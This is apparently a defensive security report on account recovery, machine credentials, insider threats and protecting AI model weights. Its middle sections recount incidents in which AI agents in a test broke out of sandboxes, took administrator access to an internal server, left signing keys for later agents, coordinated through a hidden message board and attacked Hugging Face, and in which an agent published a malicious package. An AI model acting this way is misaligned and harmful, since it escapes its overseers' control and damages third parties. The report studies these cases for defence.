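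| An append-only log of every enrolment | An intruder hiding a new key by erasing the record | The enrolment itself, if nobody reads the log |

NIST requires a user who adds a key to log in at the highest assurance level the account offers, or the highest at which the new key will be used, whichever is lower. The rule sets no limit on how old that login can be, so a session like the one the intruder took over in the Mitiga case could still satisfy it.

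If the new key is in a device that isn't logged in yet, NIST allows a one-time code to connect it to one that is. The code must expire within ten minutes and may not be emailed. It must have at least 40 bits of randomness if the user also enters an identifier such as a username, or 112 bits otherwise. Forty bits allow about 1.1 trillion codes, so an intruder who could try 1,000 a second for ten minutes would have about one chance in 1.8 million of guessing right. With a six-digit code, the chance would be 60 per cent, so systems that use short codes have to limit the number of attempts. Even a long code doesn't protect a user who reads it out to a caller, so a signature from an existing key is better proof.

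For help-desk requests, Mandiant recommends a live video call on which the employee holds a government ID next to their face. The agent must also get approval from the employee's known manager, separately from the call. For a password reset, the agent must call the employee back on a number already on file. An employee number or a manager's name doesn't prove the caller's identity, because these intruders have such details from earlier thefts. Mandiant drew this advice from its own cases but gives no figures for how often each check stops a caller. It suggests the video check as a temporary measure while the risk is high. For people with read access to the weights, meeting in person seems better, since there are few of them and video is getting easier to fake.

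A face-to-face meeting helps only if the developer has something to compare the person with. NIST requires a biometric comparison, such as of a face or fingerprint, to recover an account that had both the strictest login and the strictest original identity check. If the original check was less strict, the recovery rules are the same as for a weaker class of login. A developer could therefore issue excellent security keys but replace them on much weaker evidence of identity. It can avoid this by taking each employee's photograph or fingerprint in person when it hires them.

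NIST also requires the company to support at least two addresses for notices and to send each notice to every address that isn't postal. When someone recovers an account that requires the strictest login, the company must also send a letter. One email to the employee's work address is not enough, because an intruder who controls the account can delete the email. Mandiant recommends logging deletions of security notices for this reason. A text message to the employee and a note to the manager would be harder to suppress.

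The company must record when it accepted each key, and NIST recommends recording where the request came from, such as the network address or device. If these records are kept in an append-only log, new entries can be added but nobody, not even an administrator, can change or delete old ones. Staff can search the log for suspicious patterns. Larsen and colleagues suggest looking for a new login method added just after a failed or abandoned login check.

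The log is most useful during an eviction. Mandiant advises pausing all enrolment while responders contain an intrusion. They can then compare every active key with the log and remove any that nobody can account for before reopening enrolment.

### One lost laptop, two phone calls

Suppose a thief steals a bag containing an engineer's laptop and security key on a Monday morning. The engineer still has his phone, and he calls the help desk at 09:00. After only a quick check of who is calling, the agent suspends the key, disconnects the laptop and ends the engineer's sessions. NIST supports acting this fast, because leaving a compromised key active usually does more harm than disabling one by mistake. An impostor making this call could at worst lock the engineer out for a few hours.

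At 09:20 an impostor calls and gives the engineer's name, employee number and manager. The caller claims to have lost their key and to need a new phone enrolled before a meeting. The company applies the same rules to both requests.

| Check | The engineer | The impostor |
|---|---|---|
| Signature from an existing key | Cannot give one, so he needs recovery | Cannot give one either |
| Call back to the number on file | Answers, and confirms that he reported a theft | Does not receive the call |
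| Identity check in person | Reaches the office at 11:00 and matches the photograph taken when he was hired | Would have to appear at the office |
| Approval by the manager | The manager speaks to him and approves at 11:20 | The manager knows nothing of a new phone and refuses |
| Company hardware | Enrols a laptop and security key from the company's stock at 11:45 | Cannot enrol a phone |
| Notice | Receives one that gives the serial number of his new key | Would alert the engineer to a device he does not recognise |
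| 24-hour wait for weights | Regains access at 11:45 on Tuesday | Would leave the engineer a day to object |

The engineer loses nearly three hours of ordinary work and almost 27 hours of access to the weights. If he were far from any office, a video check and a courier might add a day or two.

The impostor would fail the first check that the company applied properly, but agents make mistakes and criminals sometimes take over phone numbers. Suppose an agent skipped the rules and enrolled the impostor's phone at 09:30. The engineer would receive a notice that morning, when he was already expecting one about his own replacement device. If it read only "a new device has joined your account", he might think it referred to his replacement. He would be much less likely to make that mistake if the notice gave the type of device, the time and the office. The waiting period would give him until 09:30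 on Tuesday to raise the alarm before anyone could use the phone to reach any weights.

Two recovery requests for one account within 20 minutes are suspicious in themselves. The agent should freeze enrolment on the account until someone has met the engineer, even though this may delay him when he is in a hurry.

### False alarms and lockouts

Most enrolments are legitimate, so most alerts about them will be false. If a company has 2,000 employees who each enrol a new device every two years, it will have 1,000 enrolments a year, or about four each working day. If each one triggers an alert and an intruder is behind only one, the other 999 alerts are false, and a busy security team may stop checking alerts.

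The team still has time to ask employees about each enrolment. At five minutes each, 1,000 questions take about 83 hours a year, and software can send most of them. If 50 of the employees can read weights, only about 25 alerts a year will concern them, and someone can telephone each time. Allowing only company hardware cuts the work further, because software can match each enrolment to a record of the devices the company has issued, and the team needs to investigate only those without a match. FireEye could not have done this so easily if its staff could register any phone they had just bought.

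Lockouts take more time. If each of the 2,000 employees loses or breaks a key once every five years, the company has 400 recoveries a year. Making each person wait a full day to regain access to everything would waste 400 working days a year. If the wait applies only to the weights, it affects about ten recoveries a year among the 50 people with access to them, and they can do other work in the meantime.

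A spare key would reduce even that, and NIST encourages users to have a second way to log in. If the engineer had kept an enrolled spare in a locked drawer at the office, he could have used it to approve his replacement key. But a spare carried in the same bag as the first key is no help, and the company has to track twice as many keys.

The company should also expect pressure for exceptions, particularly from senior staff with an urgent deadline. It should resist, because a well-prepared impostor would first ask for an emergency exception. Resisting is easier if at least two people can do each urgent task, so that one person's lockout never stops the work.

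### Customers who come back after a ban

An AI developer can check its employees this carefully because it knows who they are and can ask them to come to an office. It knows far less about its API customers, and a banned customer can return by opening an account under a different name.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers of doing this on a large scale. By Anthropic's count, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or about 670 per account. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the developers went through resellers that ran large networks of accounts. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. One network had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers'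 requests with those of unrelated customers.

Anthropic based its accusations on network addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It did not publish the underlying data, so outsiders cannot check the accusations. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* noted that none of the three labs had responded publicly by publication.

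Banning accounts one at a time fails here because nothing obvious connects a new account to the banned one. Anthropic therefore looks for signs that many accounts belong together, such as shared payment methods, matching timing and thousands of similar requests about one narrow skill. It has also tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which the networks exploited most often. Stricter identity checks for everyone would slow the networks further but would also deter honest customers.

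These accounts copied the model's behaviour, not its weights. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers, and the new model can imitate some of the original's abilities. Banning an account still stops it from collecting more answers, but Anthropic cannot take back the ones it has already given.

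## How can software accounts and AI agents be kept from renewing their own access?

A company can give each program a credential that lasts minutes and covers one task, and prevent the program from issuing credentials itself. An intruder who takes over the program then has access only while the company lets the program run. Many companies instead store long-lived secrets for their programs, which are harder to control than employees' logins.

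### Why software accounts are harder to secure

A machine identity is an account used by software, such as a service, a build system or an AI agent. When a program runs unattended, nobody is there to touch a security key, so developers usually store a password or key where the program can read it. If someone adds a second key to the program's account, the company has no employee to ask about it.

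Stored secrets tend to spread. A developer copies a key into a build system so that tests can run, another team copies the build settings, and an error message puts the key in a log. After a few years, people may no longer know where all the copies are or what depends on them. One such secret was the token that 33 of Trivy's workflows shared.

### $600,000 of model use in three weeks

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had an access key stolen in March 2026 (METR, 2026). A researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud machine behind a Google login. A fault in the app silently switched off the login check, leaving the machine open to the internet for several days. An intruder got one of the agents to reveal a key for the account METR used for public models, then added their own login key to the machine. Over three weeks, they used credits worth about $600,000.

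METR gives several reasons why it was slow to notice. Its staff were used to heavy use and to meaningless error messages from large tests, and not everyone could see on its dashboard which requests the provider had refused for exceeding its limits. The model developer had donated the credits, so there was no bill to attract attention, and METR could not set a spending limit on that kind of key.

A limit for the whole organisation might not have helped much, because METR's legitimate use can be as heavy as the intruder's. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) took about $400,000 of credits. A separate key and limit for each project would work better. With a limit of $1,000 a day on the stolen key, the intruder could have used at most $21,000 in three weeks, and the researcher would probably have asked why the key kept hitting its limit.

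Small customers need spending limits even more. Maruccia, in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, cites a developer's Reddit post about a three-developer team in Mexico that normally paid $180 a month and was billed $82,000 for two days of use after its key was stolen. At that average rate, a limit of ten times the team's usual monthly bill would have stopped the thief in just over an hour.

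METR stopped the machine, revoked all of the researcher's access, replaced every credential on the machine and wiped the researcher's laptop. Replacing only the stolen key would have left the intruder's own login in place. METR has since added spending alerts where it can. An alert or limit reduces the loss from a stolen key, but the key still works until someone revokes it.

### Credentials that a program does not store

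Suppose a program tests a new model every night and has to read the model's weights. SPIFFE, an open standard for machine identities, lets the program do this without a stored secret.

1. An administrator writes two rules in advance. The first gives the name "nightly test" to one program on one group of machines. The second lets a program with that name read one weight file.
2. When a machine starts, its security chip or cloud platform signs a statement of which machine it is. This is platform attestation. A central service called the issuer checks the statement against its list.
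3. The program asks a helper on the same machine for a credential. The helper asks the operating system which program is making the request, so the program needs no password.
4. The helper makes a new key pair, and the issuer signs a certificate that ties the public key to the name "nightly test" for ten minutes.
5. The storage service checks the certificate and lets the program read the file.
6. If the test is still running when the certificate is about to expire, the helper asks for another one and the issuer checks its rules again.

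SPIFFE defines the format of the names and certificates, and how a program requests them. The company chooses how long the certificates last and what each name may do.

Workload identity federation does the same job between two organisations' systems. When a developer's build runs on GitHub, for example, GitHub can sign a token that identifies the build's repository and workflow. The developer's cloud provider checks the token and exchanges it for a temporary credential, so nobody has to store a cloud key in the build system. The rule for accepting tokens must name the exact repository, because a rule that accepts any build on GitHub can let in a stranger's build too.

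An intruder who copies the test program's disk or settings now gets nothing of lasting use. One who copies the certificate and its private key from memory can use them for at most ten minutes. But an intruder who controls the running program can keep getting new certificates, much as malware on the researcher's laptop could keep getting new cookies. To evict the intruder, the company stops the program, deletes the first rule and waits for the last certificate to expire.

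Short certificate lifetimes also mean that a failure of the issuer can cause an outage. If programs renew ten-minute certificates after five minutes, the first ones will lose access about five minutes after the issuer fails. A company could give ordinary services one-hour certificates and use ten-minute certificates for services that read weights.

### The issuer and its signing key

If someone steals the issuer's signing key, the company has the same problem Microsoft had in 2023, and neither attestation nor short lifetimes help. An intruder who can change the issuer's rules could do just as much damage by adding a rule that gives their own program the name "nightly test".

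The signing key should be kept in hardware that prevents its export, on machines that run nothing else. A second person should approve every change to the rules. Services can also reject certificates with a longer lifetime than the issuer grants, and check the certificates they accept against the issuer's records.

The helper also needs protection, because an intruder with full control of a machine can pretend to be any program on it and collect every program's certificates. A program that reads weights should not share a machine with code that the company does not trust, including code that an AI agent writes and runs.

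### OpenAI, July 2026: removal and return

In summer 2026, the intruders in OpenAI's research systems were its own AI agents, programs in which a model chooses and carries out actions. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. It had reduced the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no internet access.

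All the agents could reach Artifactory, an internal server that supplied them with software packages, and many logged in with the same credential. Since May, agents had been using the server to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. The test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. The agents were looking for a way to pass the test and treated the server's defences as another obstacle to passing.

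| Date (UTC) | Access the agents gained | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Administrator access to Artifactory and two lasting administrator accounts | |
| 27 June | | Traced an alert to the test; on-call staff advised that it did not have to stop |
| 5 July | | Took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 6 July | | Brought a rebuilt server online without the shared credential |
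| 7 July | | Resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Internet access and a new message board | |
| 13 July | Artifactory's signing key and a forged administrator token | |
| 19 July | Administrator access again, from signing material left in readable storage | Received an alert and began stopping the test |
| 20 July | | Removed 22 administrator accounts, blocked the test and began a wider rebuild |

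Responders found the June intrusion only because the agents' heavy use had made the server fail. They then took many of the steps a good eviction requires, keeping the server's storage as evidence, removing the accounts, blocking the flaw that had given administrator access and reporting it to JFrog, the maker of Artifactory. The first internet access after the rebuild came at 00:06 on 8 July, within about a day of the restart.

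*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* (Willison, 2026) lists the first revocation under 4 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August. The later report puts the server failure late on 4 July and the revocation on 5 July, which fits its more detailed log.

The agents that regained administrator access on 19 July came from a different model and a separate run of the test than the earlier agents. The earlier agents had left three things in a part of Artifactory that anyone could read without logging in: a signing key, the means to decrypt it, and code for making tokens. The later agents found these and used them to make an administrator token. OpenAI notes that this meant they didn't need to keep a hidden program on the server.

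Each agent's run ended, but what it had written to shared storage remained for the next one. A persistent intruder is usually pictured instead as someone who remembers the network and comes back to it. Training may also have carried something over, because the research model had trained while the message board and the internet route were open. OpenAI believes this training probably made such a board a more obvious idea.

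On 19 July the agents took over the group of machines running Artifactory. They read 956 secrets from a cloud store, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report a theft of weights, but a weight thief would look for administrator access and a store of secrets.

OpenAI received the alert at 12:03 and began stopping the test at 17:37. Overnight, responders removed the accounts, disabled 311 package folders that agents had used for messages and closed the known routes to administrator access. They wiped the compromised machines and began rebuilding the whole group, along with its database and storage. At first they blocked all outgoing connections from the agents' sandboxes, and they later removed Artifactory from that environment.

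OpenAI could also lock up the weights the intruder ran on, which no defender can do to a human intruder. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down everything using that family of research models and restricted access to their weights. On 29 July it found one more saved version in use, so even here its list of versions in use had been incomplete.

Nobody independent has checked OpenAI's account of its own clean-up. CrowdStrike, which OpenAI hired, validated key findings. METR's investigators, who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, looked mainly at how the agents behaved between 7 and 13 July. Their review did not cover the later compromise of OpenAI's systems or its repair.

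### An outside machine in Hugging Face's network

The agents used their internet access to attack Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold material from the test. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers, gained administrator access to several groups of machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

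One of the stolen credentials was a key for adding machines to Hugging Face's private network. The agents took it on the evening of 11 July and used it almost 27 hours later to add a machine that an unrelated customer was renting from Modal, a cloud computing service. Hugging Face's network then treated the machine as internal, and within two hours the agents were downloading source code through it.

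Tailscale, the maker of the network software, argues that workload identity federation, better use of network logs and safer default settings could have reduced the risk. It is defending and selling its own product, but the argument about federation is sound. Federation would have required a signed statement of where the machine was running, and a rented machine at Modal could not have supplied the right one. Federation would not have stopped agents already on Hugging Face's own machines.

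Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had broken in. By then it had closed the flaws they had used, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the credentials it knew the agents had touched. It had also started replacing other credentials as a precaution. The intrusion had spread over a weekend, and the company had changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes on any day.

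The work did not depend on knowing who the intruder was. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own clean-up, which helped OpenAI recognise that both companies were investigating the same incident.

The clean-up seems to have held, since OpenAI's timeline shows no activity at Hugging Face after 13 July. But Hugging Face never had to keep out 700 agents that were all still trying to return. METR found that many agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, for reasons it could not establish, and that messages fell sharply towards the end of the 13th.

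The two companies' accounts differ in several places:

- Hugging Face's reconstruction, as Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes it, runs from 9 to 13 July. OpenAI dates the compromise to 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face was counting an earlier stage in which the agents worked through other companies' systems.
- Hugging Face's first notice mentions a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. OpenAI's later list is much longer and includes credentials for cloud services, source code and staff messaging.
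- The first notice found no tampering with public datasets. OpenAI describes agents using public datasets on the site to pass commands and store stolen files. Both can be true if the agents had created those datasets themselves, although OpenAI writes that they "repurposed" one.

The second difference is probably because the first notice came out within days, while Hugging Face was still assessing the damage. Hugging Face published a much fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Two days later, in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) complained that OpenAI had offered far less. OpenAI published its full report only after that.

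### Would the lessons have prevented the return?

OpenAI removed the shared credential on 5 and 6 July, but the agents came back. According to Willison's timeline, their new message board used a part of the server that required no login. On 9 July, Artifactory gave year-long tokens to agents that had not logged in. Separate credentials for each agent would have made the logs clearer and revocation easier, but only if the server had refused anyone without one.

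Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, blames the design instead. The agents were isolated from one another, but they could all reach Artifactory, which was connected to the outside network. This design explains the events better than the shared credential does, because Artifactory remained in place after the first clean-up and the agents found new ways through it. OpenAI effectively accepted this when it removed Artifactory from the environment.

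Attestation would have done little against these agents inside OpenAI. Each one was running where OpenAI had put it, so it would have passed every check and received a valid credential. Tightly limiting what that credential allowed would have helped.

The lesson from the leftover signing key is harder to apply. Responders could not have replaced it in the first clean-up, because the agents stole a key from the rebuilt server eight days later, presumably the same one that others found on 19 July. Nobody at OpenAI noticed the theft for six days. Replacing the signing key every day, and making the server reject the old one, would have made the leftover key useless by 19 July. Agents that still controlled the server could have taken the new key as well, unless hardware protected it.

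Earlier alerts gave OpenAI several chances to stop the test. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, one day after the agents first gained administrator access, responders knew the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. But no rule required staff to stop the test. After the first clean-up, the incident response leaders still did not understand the message board's significance.

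OpenAI has since changed the default, so staff should now pause the activity that triggered an alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The alerts come from monitoring software that reads the agents' written reasoning and flags the most serious signs around the clock. OpenAI claims that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, but it judged the software on an incident it already understood and gives no false-alarm rate. The 30-minute rule seems the more valuable change, since staff also received an alert in June.

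Restarting on 7 July was the most avoidable mistake. OpenAI had repaired the flaw it knew about, but it had not worked out why agents kept attacking the server or how they were cooperating. A longer investigation might have missed the next flaw, which nobody knew about yet, but it would have given OpenAI reason to remove the connection between the sandboxes and the outside before restarting. On 6 July, before the cybersecurity tests resumed, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. OpenAI doesn't say who made them, but coming straight after a clean-up, they were a warning that needed an explanation.

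METR made a similar mistake on a smaller scale. During an attack campaign against its public systems in May 2026, METR took nearly all of them offline. A few days later, it restored one with a flaw it hadn't noticed, which could expose unpublished data. An outside researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers did not try that system again, and METR believes they never used the flaw.

### Limiting what an AI agent can renew

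SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the remedies are still minimal permissions, short-lived credentials and close monitoring of machine identities. In its view, only the intruder's speed and independence were new, while OpenAI calls the incident a critical shift. SANS is mostly right about the remedies, but the events of 19 July show that companies also have to clear whatever one agent can leave for the next, including files, folder names and cached packages, before another agent starts, a step many would overlook.

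Four arrangements would make it much harder for an agent to extend its own access:

- The agent's account can't create accounts, tokens, rules or network connections. OpenAI now has controls meant to stop its research programs from changing their own network limits.
- A separate program outside the sandbox holds the credential. The agent sends it a request, and the program checks the request and adds the credential. The agent then has no credential to post on a message board.
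- The issuer renews a credential only while the scheduler lists the task as running, and a person has to approve any extension beyond the planned end.
- Staff can stop every agent of one kind with a single command. OpenAI is building such a tool.

The separate program also becomes a target, as Artifactory did, so it should accept only a short list of requests and have no general internet access.

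An agent can also obtain credentials that nobody gave it. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* describes a test in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. A security company's scanner installed it and exposed credentials, which the agent used to enter that company's systems. Tight limits on the agent's own account would not have prevented this. Anthropic needed to stop the agent from publishing anything outside the test, and the security company needed to keep useful credentials out of reach of the packages its scanner examined.

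## What can be done about people who are entitled to access?

A company can set up its systems so that nobody can read the model weights without a second person involved, for longer than a task requires, or without leaving a record. Stricter identity checks don't help much, because an employee who steals weights usually logs in as herself, from a genuine laptop and with a properly enrolled security key. Most of her requests are ordinary work. If she copies a weight file on Monday to test the model and again on Tuesday to sell it, the identity provider approves a valid login both times.

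Insiders also matter when the intruder started outside, because someone who has lost every stolen credential can still bribe an employee to let them back in.

### Five kinds of insider

Insiders have different motives, and a control that stops one kind may do nothing about another.

| Insider | What happens | What helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Thief | An employee copies files for money, a rival or a new business | Limits on what one person can read alone |
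| Coerced or recruited employee | An outsider threatens, pays or persuades an employee to help | A second approver whom the outsider has not reached; a safe way to report the approach |
| False employee | Someone gets the job under another person's name | An identity check in person before the first laptop |
| Careless colleague | An employee copies weights to a convenient but poorly protected place | Tools that do the work without handing over the file |
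| Leaver | An account, key or laptop still works after the job ends | Removal of all access on the same day |

### Linwei Ding and Google's chip technology

Linwei Ding joined Google in May 2019 and wrote software that made graphics processors more efficient at machine learning. According to his indictment, he began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. He copied the contents into new documents before uploading them, which helped him avoid detection. Meanwhile he was secretly working with two companies in China, one of which he had founded. A colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was at work when he was in China.

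The indictment also describes how Google found out. In December 2023 Google noticed a newer upload and questioned Ding, who said he wanted a record of his own work and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google suspended his access and searched his past network activity only after learning, later that month, that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. That search revealed the earlier uploads.

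Police arrested Ding in March 2024 on four counts of trade secret theft, according to Fortune's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024). Prosecutors later added charges. In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The jury deliberated for about three hours, Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine. As of early October 2026, no sentence appears to be public.

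The stolen files covered Google's own AI chips, its graphics processors and its networking hardware, according to Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups* (2026). The reports of the case do not mention model weights.

Google's records were good enough to reconstruct the theft, but nobody searched them in time. Google also accepted an employee's explanation and left his access in place. A company that finds an unexplained copy of weights should suspend the person's access before hearing the explanation, because an honest employee loses only a few days of access.

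### xAI's claims against a departing engineer

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li. It alleged that in July he had copied confidential information about its chatbot Grok to a personal device, deleted logs and renamed files to hide this, and resigned a few days later. According to xAI, he had accepted a job at OpenAI and sold about $7 million of xAI stock. xAI also claimed that when it questioned him, he admitted taking files. No court seems to have ruled on whether these allegations are true.

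xAI sued OpenAI separately for trade secret theft, and lost. Judge Rita Lin first dismissed that suit in February 2026, writing that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI around the same time but to no misconduct by OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). In June she dismissed it again without a further chance to amend it. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Elon Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* reports her finding that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything, or that its engineers knew he might have. OpenAI denied wanting or having xAI's secrets and said that Li never worked there, according to Konduparty (2026).

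A lawsuit is a weak fallback for a company that has lost files. The litigator Sarah Tishler explains in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler quoted in Ars Technica article about xAI v. OpenAI lawsuit* that xAI had to show that OpenAI received and used the secrets, and that showing files were downloaded is not enough on its own. The reports of both suits concern confidential information such as source code and do not mention stolen weights.

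If xAI's dates are right, closing Li's account on the day he resigned would have been too late. xAI would have needed to notice the copying when it happened, or at least to review his recent downloads as soon as he gave notice. The alleged deletion of logs is also a reason to send logs from employees' laptops to another system as they are recorded.

### Employees hired under false names

North Korea uses stolen or borrowed identities to place IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies, mainly to earn money for its government. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers get jobs at more than 300 American companies. The companies sent laptops to her home, and she kept them running so that workers connecting from abroad seemed to be in the United States. Prosecutors said the scheme brought in about $17 million.

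The security training company KnowBe4 reported in 2024 that it had hired one of these workers for its AI team. He had passed four video interviews and a background check using a stolen American identity and an altered photograph. KnowBe4 noticed malware on his new laptop almost immediately, isolated the laptop and said it had lost no data. Neither case is known to have involved model weights.

These workers would have passed most of the controls on keys and devices. The company had issued the laptop, its chip was genuine, and the first enrolment was for a real employee record. A security key that requires a touch would add little, since the person hosting the laptop could touch it. An employer can defeat the arrangement by handing over the laptop and key in person and checking the new employee against an identity document. A developer could also require people who will work with weights to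 come to an office every week, where an accomplice would have to impersonate the worker in front of colleagues.

### Access for one task and a limited time

Standing access is convenient because it lets a person open a file whenever they like, but anyone who takes over that person's account can open it too. Anthropic's 2023 post *Frontier model security* proposed that nobody should have lasting access to critical systems. Staff would instead ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason. Anthropic noted that large technology companies already worked this way, and argued that small AI developers could too.

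Suppose 50 people at a company each need to work directly with the weights about ten times a year, for two hours at a time. With standing access, their accounts could open the file for a combined 438,000 hours a year. Granting access only on request would cut that to 1,000 hours, or about 0.2 per cent. An intruder with a stolen session would then usually be unable to open the file without making a request that someone else reads.

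Many people do not need a copy of the weights, because most uses do not require flexible read access to them, as RAND observes. The researcher's test service, for example, gives her only the model's answers. Anthropic's plans from October 2024, kept on a later page (Anthropic, 2026), described such tools, along with separate clearance levels and permissions for each role. Good tools are also the best help for the careless colleague, who usually copies a file because the approved way of working is too slow.

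### Two people for one copy

If two people must approve access to the weights, the storage system itself has to refuse access until it has both approvals. Otherwise, one person could still open the file alone. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system in which any employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second party's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically.

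Suppose the researcher has to copy a model to a separate group of machines for a test. A strict version of such a system could work like this:

1. She requests one named file, one destination and two hours of access, gives her reason, and signs the request with her security key.
2. The system picks an approver at random from a list of qualified people and excludes her and anyone who reports to her.
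3. The approver reads the details on his own device, checks that the test is planned, and signs the same request with his key.
4. The storage service verifies that the two signatures cover identical details and belong to two different people. It then allows a copy to that destination only.
5. After two hours the permission ends and the service stops any transfer still running.

The signatures must cover the details of the request, because an approver who only clicks "yes" could be approving something else. If the researcher, or malware on her laptop, changed the destination after an approver signed, the signature would no longer match the request and the copy would fail.

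How much safer it is to require a second person's approval depends on how easily a thief can choose that person. Suppose each of the 50 people has a 1 per cent chance of being willing to steal the weights in a given year. With standing access, one willing person is enough, and the chance that there is at least one is about 40 per cent. If two people must cooperate, the chance that there are at least two willing people is about 9 per cent, and they would still have to find each other. If the system picks the approver at random from the other 49, a thief's request has only about a 2 per cent chance of reaching a single accomplice. The system should keep the same approver when someone withdraws a request and submits it again. Otherwise, the thief could keep resubmitting until the accomplice is picked.

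The 1 per cent figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that each person's willingness is independent of everyone else's. That assumption would be false if a state recruited several employees. Even so, choosing approvers at random takes little effort and is plainly better than letting people ask a friend for approval.

### One person with two identities

All of this fails if one person can act as both requester and approver. Suppose an IT administrator is allowed to work with weights and can also enrol keys. He could enrol a key in the name of an approver who is on long leave, make a request as himself and approve it as the absent colleague.

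| Check | Two people | One person with two identities |
|---|---|---|
| Two valid signatures | Yes | Yes |
| Two separate keys and accounts | Yes | Yes |
| Someone else can refuse | Yes | No |
| Who can explain the copy later | Both people | The administrator; the colleague knows nothing about it |

The system's checks all pass, but the company is again trusting one person. Random selection would delay him, but he could enrol keys for several absent colleagues. A false employee who holds two jobs at the company under different names could do the same, as could an intruder who finds a former employee's account still on the list.

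The remedy is separation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive process so that no one person controls all of it. People who enrol devices should not have access to weights or be on the list of approvers. Changing the list should require two people from outside the enrolment team, and every existing approver should be notified. There could be a one-week delay before anyone can use a newly enrolled key to approve anything. Software accounts and AI agents should never count as the second person, since whoever controls the software would control the approval.

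Someone who can edit the storage service's code could remove the check for a second signature. Anthropic's October 2024 plans therefore combined approval by several people with mandatory review of code changes. The company later required signatures on code changes and made specific teams responsible for critical parts of the code.

A very small developer may not have enough staff to fill separate roles, but it can still require two people for each enrolment and each rule change. This blocks the simplest route for an insider acting alone.

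### Records and departures

Administrators can usually delete records on the machines they run, so they should not run the machine that stores the records of their own actions. Each system can send its log entries within seconds to a separate service, managed by a different team that has no rights over the weights. If each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before it, removing or changing an entry creates a mismatch. The log team could hide the mismatch by recalculating the fingerprints, so someone outside the team should regularly save a copy of the latest one.

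Anthropic also planned to use fake model weights as a trap. Nobody needs to open such a file for work, so an attempt to open one is a much clearer warning than a large download, which may be part of someone's job.

When an employee leaves, the personnel system should tell the identity provider to close the account at a set hour. For someone the company dismisses, that hour should be the start of the meeting. Closing the account is only part of the job, because sessions and derived credentials can outlast it. On the same day, staff should

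- end all sessions and revoke the person's tokens, keys and enrolled devices
- collect the laptop and security keys
- replace any shared secret the person knew
- hand each software account the person managed to a named colleague, and replace its credentials
- remove the person from the approvers' list
- review the person's access to weights over at least the previous three months.

A researcher who resigns usually works through a notice period. She rarely needs to copy weights in those last weeks, so the company can withdraw her permission to copy them on the day she gives notice and let her finish her other work.

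Contractors are easy to miss because they may not appear in the personnel system. Each contractor's account should have an end date from the start, so that it closes unless someone renews it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* relays a report that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through access given to a contractor, on the day of the model's limited release. Reaching the model is different from obtaining its weights.

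### Anthropic's exclusion of some insiders

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's set of protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. At this level, Anthropic's policy requires the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". In May 2025 a dispute arose over which insiders count among those attackers.

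Until 14 May, Anthropic's policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". That day, the company extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, and called this a minor revision. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

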